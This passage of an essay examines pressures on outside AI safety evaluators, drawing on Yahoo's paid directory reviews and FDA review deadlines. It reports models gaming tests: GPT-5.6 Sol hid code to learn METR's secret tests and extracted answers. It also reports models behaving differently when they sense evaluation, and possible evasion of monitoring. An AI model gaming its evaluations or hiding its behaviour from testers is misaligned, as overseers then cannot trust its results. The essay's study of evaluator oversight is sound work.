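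Repeat checks would stretch the same people further. Their results would also be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. Two AI evaluators may disagree because one was lenient or because the other was better at eliciting the system's capabilities. An accuracy bonus might encourage evaluators to use the methods they expected the checker to use, which would be a poor way to find unfamiliar hazards. It would be safer to use the checks to find serious omissions than to rank evaluators by small differences in their scores.

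Developers have legitimate security reasons to object to an evaluator they didn't choose. An evaluator may see an unreleased model or learn how to get past its safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who work for competing developers could leak information between them. A regulator could vet evaluators in advance and let a developer object to one on security grounds. But every objection gives the developer some control over the choice. If it could reject one of three candidates without giving a reason, it could always remove the strictest. Requiring written reasons and having someone outside the company judge them would make this harder.

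Delay is a more practical problem. Apollo's evaluations of two successive OpenAI models appeared 103 days apart, so a regulator that took two months to assign an evaluator would use up more than half of that time. The regulator could avoid this delay by assigning evaluators for a fixed term before anyone knew which models would need testing. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year in fields where a reviewer needs time to learn how a client works. Such terms would suit AI developers, whose internal systems are complicated. A long term is also less dangerous if the developer can't renew it.

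Assigning evaluators also moves pressure from the evaluator to whoever controls the list of eligible evaluators. AI companies can lobby their government to exclude an inconvenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues would give their proposed oversight body several sources of funding, let more than one government appoint and remove its board members, and draw many of those members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

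The Gujarat trial is less reassuring about regulators than about auditors, because the researchers drew the lots and raised the money, which left the regulator little opportunity to favour anyone. An AI regulator could copy part of this arrangement by publishing its list of qualified evaluators and holding the draw in public. But it would still decide who got onto the list, and developers would have good reason to focus their lobbying on that decision.

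## Access and publication terms as sources of pressure

Yahoo's editors did not need an applicant's permission to look at a site or publish what they wrote about it. An evaluator of an unreleased AI system depends on the developer for access and often for permission to publish, so the developer can put pressure on the evaluator without paying it anything. Having a regulator choose evaluators by lottery would not by itself remove this pressure, because someone would still have to decide what each evaluator could see and publish.

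The earlier calculation about repeat contracts applies to access as well as fees. In one of the invented cases, a harsh report that cut the chance of rehire from 90% to 60% cost an evaluator three future fees. If METR's chance of getting access again fell by the same amount, it would lose three opportunities to do the work its donors support, but no money.

### Why evaluators want to work inside developers

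Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do serious damage while only the developer's own staff are using it, for example by starting a rogue deployment inside the company or trying to corrupt its successor. The risk also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

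An evaluator can examine these things through an embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside the developer with access to some internal systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise on 12 September.

Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. A bank supervisor's authority comes from the law, so the bank cannot remove the supervisor for asking an awkward question.

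Closer access also means that evaluators see more material the developer wants to keep secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this material to evaluators and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Readers then have to trust some conclusions without seeing the material behind them.

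### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR has six people on the team and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic provides equipment and a workspace and can require some sensitive findings to be removed.

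OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, apart from free tokens | Undisclosed | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
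| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Approval of staff | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI must approve them |
| Contact with employees | About fifteen interviews in the first assessment | Free with pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Unclear |
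| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information |
| Right to publish | Yes, without a veto | Yes, two reports | Yes, but only on released models |
| Appeal | Unclear | OpenAI has a dispute procedure | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee |

The payment terms for OpenAI's other two assessors are less clear, though METR's policy rules out a fee. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's promise that METR would set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of the software that monitors OpenAI's models for misbehaviour.

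Goodfire's fee, if it has one, is undisclosed. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information, a technology publication, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But a possible takeover gives an evaluator's owners a much stronger reason to please a developer than a review fee does, and a policy on fees would not cover it.

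### What Transluce accepted without a fee

A developer can have considerable control over an evaluator it does not pay, as Transluce's pilot with OpenAI shows. From early December 2026, Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in how the task is scored). They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes before it answers. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

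OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable because they will see company secrets. But an evaluator that wants to avoid delay might leave out a researcher who has publicly criticised the company, even if the company hasn't objected. There is no evidence that Transluce has done this.

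Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the pilot includes at least one such model. Apollo argued for embedded assessment on the grounds that some of the most severe risks arise before release, so this restriction applies where inside access is most useful.

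Such a bar can make the public record look too reassuring even if everyone behaves well. Suppose an evaluator examined ten models and found serious faults in three, and the developer responsibly decided not to release two of those three. The public would see results for eight models, one of them faulty, so the published rate of serious faults would be 12.5%, although the evaluator had found a rate of 30%.

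Transluce has obtained several protections in return. It will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can also say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected those conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

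Disputes go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, although Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee is supposed to oversee the company independently, and its members can compare the public and private versions. But the foundation owns part of the company under review, so Transluce cannot appeal to anyone without a stake in OpenAI.

OpenAI and Transluce also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. The six weeks end around mid-January, so Transluce may be writing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the second, as a paid evaluator might finish one report while hoping for another contract.

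### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's work at Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer limiting what an evaluator could publish, and no fee was involved. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

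METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. METR could state the main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

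This is a plausible reason, but the redactions leave readers with little to check. One measurement that METR published uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Because these estimates vary so widely, the redacted evidence could matter a great deal, and outsiders cannot tell which conclusion it supports.

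METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Another team might have interpreted the same documents differently. Critics could ordinarily settle this by examining the evidence themselves, but they can't see the redacted material.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

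METR disagreed with Anthropic in public despite the redactions. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, and METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

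Two weeks earlier, METR had published another review under terms that gave Anthropic more power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

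Anthropic removed most of the best evidence when it had no veto, yet made no cuts when it had the power to cut everything. How much METR had seen probably explains the difference. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal risk report, so it probably contained few secrets. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of pressure. A developer that shows an evaluator very little may have nothing to remove, and its evaluator's report will look less constrained than METR's.

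A veto also affects which reports readers see. The October review shows that Anthropic allowed one report to be published, but outsiders might not have heard about a report it had blocked. Removing the veto was an improvement, even though the next report had more gaps.

### Good relations and the silent exit

METR relied on four developers' cooperation for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report explains that METR first wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose before it wrote the public version.

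METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped its choices. This admission is stronger evidence than a critic's suspicion, because METR had nothing to gain by making it. It also shows that refusing fees does not remove an evaluator's wish to please the companies it evaluates. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so it needs the companies to agree to it again.

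METR also offered the companies a silent exit, meaning that it would not announce a company's departure from the exercise. This makes it easier for a nervous company to join, and METR can learn more from a company that joins on these terms than from one that stays away. But readers do not know whether any company left.

If companies used such an option to escape bad findings, the ones that remained would look better than the industry as a whole. In a hypothetical exercise where a third of the companies have serious weaknesses and half of those leave quietly, only one in five of the remaining companies would have serious weaknesses, since (1/6) / (5/6) = 1/5. There is no public evidence that any company left METR's exercise, but a silent exit is designed to avoid leaving such evidence.

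Yahoo's editors decided which applicants to leave out, while a silent exit gives that decision to the company under review.

### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

Some AI safety researchers think OpenAI's pilots fall far short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees help an evaluator find its blind spots. None of the assessors could read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

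If an OpenAI employee who is not on the company's approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee who wants to report a problem privately is therefore unlikely to contact Apollo. This rule matters more because evaluators and journalists have few other ways to hear about problems. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

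Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but also lets it withhold confirmation of embarrassing facts. If it does, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, according to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes. Readers would still not know what information was missing.

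OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assurance work, wrote that the assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

The last two points are fair. Transluce got raw chains of thought and an internal-only model, which it could not have examined from outside. The lack of agreed standards is a weaker defence, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months before OpenAI announced its pilots. OpenAI had no duty to adopt them, but it could have built on them. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and chose credible partners, but agrees that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

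Apollo has itself criticised the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement, and Apollo was using that right by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complaining that OpenAI had confined the work to "one part of one model's training". By then Apollo had already judged the terms too restrictive for a credible embedded evaluation. The article does not say where Meinke said this.

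Apollo's complaint about access is some evidence against the idea that evaluators keep quiet to protect their access. Apollo is complaining about OpenAI, which has repeatedly worked with it, in the middle of a pilot. But complaining about access is easier than publishing a damaging finding about a model. The complaint may even help Apollo, which will have to explain any gaps in its reports, and it harms OpenAI less than a finding that one of its models had tried to escape the company's control.

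### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September treats access and publication as seriously as money. It rules out payment that depends on findings and asks developers to give evaluators full editorial control. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The heads of Transluce and FAR.AI and staff at METR and SecureBio, who would benefit from better access, also signed, though everyone did so in a personal capacity.

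The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to have the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees, except to customers' sensitive data. This includes the systems, tools and offices that senior staff would use for a similar risk assessment, and candid one-to-one conversations with employees. As Anthropic describes it, its arrangement with METR is close to this. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's.

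The letter accepts redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The redaction process must have a time limit, since a developer could otherwise delay a report until nobody cared about the model. Intellectual property is a broad category, and it would probably cover Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence, which was that the evidence could help competitors. A developer could therefore meet the letter's condition and still remove most of the evidence behind a conclusion. The bar on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify under the letter, because it covers every result and not just the sensitive details.

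The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, so that a developer cannot punish an evaluator for choosing reasonable methods, discovering information or reaching unflattering conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum mentions lawsuits. It also mentions funding arrangements that would leave evaluators confident of staying funded after a harsh report, which a pooled fund could provide.

An evaluator is much harder to protect from losing access than from being sued. A lawsuit is public, but a developer can let a six-week pilot end without arranging another and say that its priorities have changed. The evaluator will struggle to prove otherwise. Longer agreements with fixed access would help, for the same reason that long contracts help evaluators that charge fees.

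The letter also proposes that each developer embed several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's employees. If all of them published, it would be harder for a developer to rely on the most lenient evaluator. OpenAI has four assessors but has given them mostly separate subjects, so readers will have few chances to compare two opinions on the same question.

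### Disclosing the terms

The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It gives evaluators a common basis for disclosing their working conditions, including their independence and access. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot in its final report. The Forum cites early adoption by METR, SecureBio and Transluce, but says that making embedded evaluators effective will take far more work.

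This remedy resembles the disclosure that FTC staff asked of search engines in 2002. Both leave the arrangement in place but give readers enough information to judge it. A search company could explain its fees at any time because it owned the page, but an evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement may need the developer's consent even to describe the agreement. Evaluators therefore have to secure the right to disclose before the work starts, as METR, Apollo and Transluce did.

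The FTC could also back its advice with legal action. AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its conditions can look for an evaluator that does not use it. That would change if governments or insurers accepted only evaluations that met the standard.

Disclosure may work better for AI evaluations than it did for search results. In the survey that FTC staff cited, most people said that learning about paid listings would not change which search engine they used. Regulators and insurers have more reason to act on a disclosure than search users do. If an evaluator reports that the developer refused to show it certain monitoring records, an insurer can demand them before offering cover.

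Transluce's promise to report refused requests also goes further than anything the FTC staff asked for. A list of the requests a developer refused is evidence of how that developer behaved, and readers could compare such lists across developers.

But telling readers that most of the important evidence is missing does not give them the evidence. Someone independent of the developer would have to read the unredacted report and confirm that the public version summarized it fairly. OpenAI's board committee will be able to do this for Transluce's report. A government regulator could do the same without owning part of the company.

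## Where the comparison fails because evaluations bear on safety

Yahoo's editors could make a mistake without putting anyone in danger. If they listed a useless site, a searcher could see that and go back. An evaluator that misses a hazard in an AI system may leave people, including those who have never used the system, exposed to a cyberattack or an epidemic. Yahoo's record still helps explain how fees can change a reviewer's incentives, but it is a poor guide to how much bias people can tolerate or how quickly a reviewer should work.

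### What a wrong verdict costs

Yahoo probably did the most harm when it wrongly rejected a good business, because potential customers might never find it. The owner had good reason to notice and complain, and a paying owner could appeal. In AI evaluation, the more dangerous mistake is clearing a system with a serious hazard. The developer benefits from this mistake, at least until something goes wrong, and is unlikely to appeal a clean report. The people at risk may not know the system was evaluated.

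The same small bias can therefore do very different amounts of damage. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that charging a fee makes a reviewer slightly more lenient, so that wrongful approvals rise from 2% to 3% of all reviews. Suppose also that each bad site in the web directory wastes 30 seconds for each of 1,000 visitors, whose time is valued at $20 an hour, and that a missed hazard in the AI system has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage.

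| | Web directory | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful approvals per 100 reviews | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of each one | $167 | $100 million |
| Expected cost of the bias per review | $1.67 | $1 million |

Yahoo would have had little reason to remove this bias, since $1.67 is about half a percent of a $299 fee. A second editor's time would have cost more than it saved. For the AI system, a full second evaluation would be worth buying if it removed the bias and cost less than $1 million.

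The result depends heavily on the chance of an accident, which nobody knows. If the chance were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the bias would cost $100 per evaluation, and a second evaluation would waste money. But an AI evaluator can't be confident that a missed hazard would cost little, as Yahoo could be about a bad listing.

The bias would also be much harder to detect in AI evaluations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 3,800 paid reviews and 3,800 unpaid ones, and would have to know the right verdict for each. Yahoo's directory grew by about 7,600 listings every eight working days in 1997, but an evaluator that finished one evaluation a week would need 146 years to produce that many. So if nobody has caught an AI evaluator favouring its clients, that is very weak evidence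 that none does.

Mistakes are also harder to undo. Yahoo could delete a bad listing in a moment. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has released the model for download, it can't recall the copies.

### What readers can check for themselves

Everyone who followed a link from Yahoo's directory checked the editors' work, at no cost to Yahoo. The FTC's staff could treat disclosure as a remedy partly because a searcher who knew about the fees could still visit the site and judge its quality.

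Publishing more information cannot do as much for AI evaluations. Much of the evidence is confidential, and Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders would often need expert help to interpret it anyway. They want auditors to tell readers how much confidence each audit justifies, and propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible, and they place the best current work at the lowest.

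Readers therefore have to trust the evaluator, and the evaluator has to trust the developer far more than a Yahoo editor had to trust a site's owner.

METR reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. METR (2026) did not change any conclusions as a result. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", and Yahoo's editors never had to attach a similar warning to a listing.

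This difference weakens the precedent more than the difference in the size of the harm does. Defenders of paid AI evaluations can't rely on readers to catch leniency, so they need another check, such as a second evaluator with equal access.

### An uncertain finding about part of a system

An AI evaluator can rarely answer with a simple yes or no, as Yahoo did. It usually has to report a range of possibilities and explain which methods produced it. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that people question the state of the science as well as the field's independence. Weak science makes an evaluator's bias harder to detect, and it can also mislead an honest evaluator.

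METR ran into this problem when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to find out about the secret tests that METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

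| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of the estimates a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, based partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

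An evaluator that wanted to please a client could exploit this kind of uncertainty without writing anything false. METR's usual method gave the least alarming of three figures. Reporting only that figure would have been accurate but misleading, and METR published all three. Evaluators that charge fees could protect themselves by choosing their main method before they see any results and reporting what the alternatives would have shown.

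It can even be unclear whether a finding is reassuring or worrying. METR saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but it took some comfort from the fact that OpenAI had detected such incidents and told METR about them. This suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible, but it makes an evaluation harder for outsiders to judge than a website, where fewer broken links simply meant a better site.

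An evaluation may also cover only one part of what makes a system dangerous. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from a test of one component, since risk also comes from the hardware, the surrounding software and how the company makes decisions. They add that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. They want every finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Yahoo could wait a year between checks of a paying site because most sites changed slowly and a stale listing did little harm.

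### Systems that behave differently during a test

A site owner could also have fooled Yahoo by submitting a respectable site and filling it with advertisements after the editor approved it. But the new version would have been as visible as the old one, so an editor who came back would have noticed.

An AI model can behave well during a test and badly afterwards without anyone changing it, and without its developer intending to deceive anyone. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, the organisation that employs Brundage, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages from the model's written reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from about 13% to 24%. When they inserted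 such passages, the rate fell from about 25% to 19%.

Evaluators who read only a model's written reasoning can miss most cases of evaluation awareness, in which the model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs of this awareness in 6.5% of cases, but the written reasoning mentioned it in only 0.8%.

Refusing the developer's money does not help here, because a model can fool an unpaid evaluator just as easily. Deeper access would help. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary users can't do, and the Mythos Preview experiment required access to the model's internal activity. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit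 from that rule, but the experiments support it.

Yahoo's fee is a less useful precedent for the hardest evaluations. Yahoo could protect its editors' judgement by controlling what a payment bought, but an evaluator of AI systems may be completely independent financially and still reach the wrong conclusion because it couldn't look inside the model.

### Paying for speed in drug approval

Yahoo's customers paid mainly for a faster review. An editor who hurried might accept a dull site or reject a good one, but Yahoo could correct either mistake later. Drug regulation is a better guide to the effects of rushed reviews when mistakes can kill people.

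For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and patients' groups and drug companies complained that it was too slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge the companies fees, which it used to hire more staff. In exchange, the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. Like Yahoo, it promised a timely decision, not an approval. Since 1997, the targets have been six months for drugs that offer an important advance and ten months for most others. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

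In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have severe safety problems later, meaning that they left the market or received a "black box" warning, a prominent notice of serious danger. The rate was 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

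The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged that the study had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records were missing many too. In July he published corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The difference had shrunk but was still large. That is only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors could change the comparison considerably.

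In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues revisited the question with data from a longer period. They found that the FDA's decisions clustered just before its deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They estimated that these problems were associated with tens of thousands of additional hospitalisations, adverse reactions and deaths.

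They also suggested how a deadline might do this. Information from the FDA's expert committees pointed to the last stage of a review, when officials discuss remaining doubts and decide what warnings to give doctors and patients. A reviewer short of time may be right to approve a drug but get the warnings on its label wrong. Managers have reason to accept that risk, because everyone sees a missed deadline immediately and it may cost the FDA money, while a bad decision may take years to discover.

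Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, argued that the 2012 analysis also contained errors and had ignored other plausible explanations for the link. When they corrected the data and allowed for these explanations, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also responded to the 2008 study, so he had some reason to defend the agency, but that does not make the criticism wrong. One alternative explanation is that reviewers take longer over difficult drugs, which may be more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause harm.

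Evidence from other countries makes the effect of hurrying harder to dismiss. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods had more adverse effects, including deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. Cohen and colleagues think officials were rushing to finish pending work. Companies could conceivably cause the same pattern by timing their weaker applications, but it is hard to see another reason why dangerous drugs would cluster before holidays that differ between countries.

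No law set these informal deadlines, and no drug company had paid for them. Haste can therefore damage a review even without a financial conflict of interest, so an AI evaluator that refuses fees still has to worry about rushing.

### How long evaluators have before a release

An AI developer doesn't need to pay for a review deadline, because it already decides when to release the model. The European Union's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get much less time.

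The table gives some of the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Most come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. That list is a rough guide, because miclchen compiled it with the help of an AI model and asks readers to check the original sources, and because many developers don't disclose how long evaluators had.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
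|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | The UK's AI Security Institute | 8 days |
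| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | The UK's AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these evaluations lasted 20 business days. Yahoo gave its editors seven business days to review a paying site, which is more time than the British government's institute had to test Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually apply existing tests and simple prompting, and may find obvious weaknesses. They rarely have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons, so elicitation is likely to be weak.

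The time an evaluator has for testing can matter more than its honesty. Suppose that a model has a hazard, and that each working day of testing has a 10% chance of uncovering it. An honest evaluator would miss the hazard 73% of the time after three days, 59% after five and 12% after 20. Now suppose that another evaluator has 20 days but conceals one in ten of the hazards it finds to please its client. The public would not learn of the hazard about 21% of the time, compared with 59% for the honest evaluator with five days. These numbers are invented, and real tests probably find the easiest hazards first, so the extra days would help less than in this example.

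Longer testing can delay a release, and it takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues also point out that the developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days, so that the evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets. Repeating the most important tests on the final version would reduce this problem but add another delay.

Apollo Research responded differently to a shortage of time. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected to need significant time to develop the right experiments. Apollo had received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Anthropic reported Apollo's decision in the document that accompanied the release.

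The evaluator acted independently in declining, since a hurried clean report would have been more useful to Anthropic, but its refusal didn't delay the release. A developer can release a model even if the evaluator runs out of time, whereas a drug stays off the market until the FDA decides, even if the agency misses its deadline. Yahoo's applicants were in the same position as drug companies, because a site wasn't listed until an editor approved it.

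Some recent evaluations have given outsiders more time. METR spent a month on its exercise with four developers in February and March 2026. Apollo Research is running a four-month pilot at OpenAI that covers several stages of development, so it depends less on a single release date. METR says that a traditional evaluation shortly before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, however carefully the evaluators work.

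Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for drug approvals that might also suit AI. According to the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, regulators could spread approvals more evenly over time, or hold back some drugs from busy periods and review them again before final approval. The closest equivalent for AI would be a second review of evaluations that finished just before a release. That review would protect the public only if the developer had to wait for the result.

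Fees could even help if they paid for more evaluation time, rather than for an earlier answer as Yahoo's did. A contract could guarantee the evaluator 20 business days and require the developer to postpone the release if it supplied the model late.

### Whether high stakes protect independence

High stakes might also make reviewers more careful. A Yahoo editor had little to fear from approving a bad site, but an AI evaluator that concealed a hazard before a disaster could face lawsuits and lose all its clients. If evaluators feared this enough, fees might do less harm in AI evaluation than in a web directory.

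Developers may also want the truth more than Yahoo's customers did. A site owner gained nothing by being turned away, but a developer that might have to pay for an accident has reason to learn about a hazard beforehand. OpenAI's willingness to tell METR about misbehaviour inside the company is consistent with this. However, a developer can want an honest report for itself and a reassuring one for everyone else, and fear of lawsuits may strengthen both wishes.

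The threat to an evaluator's reputation works only if exposure is likely enough. In the earlier invented example, a harsh report cost an evaluator three future fees, and losing a regular client cost nine. If exposure drove away three regular clients, it would cost 27 fees. An evaluator that cared only about money would therefore be better off concealing a hazard unless the chance of exposure was above 3/27, or about 11%. The repeat checks in the earlier example, which covered one evaluation in five, gave an 18% chance, which would be enough. If only an accident with a 1% chance of happening could expose the evaluator, the risk to its reputation would be too small to protect the public.

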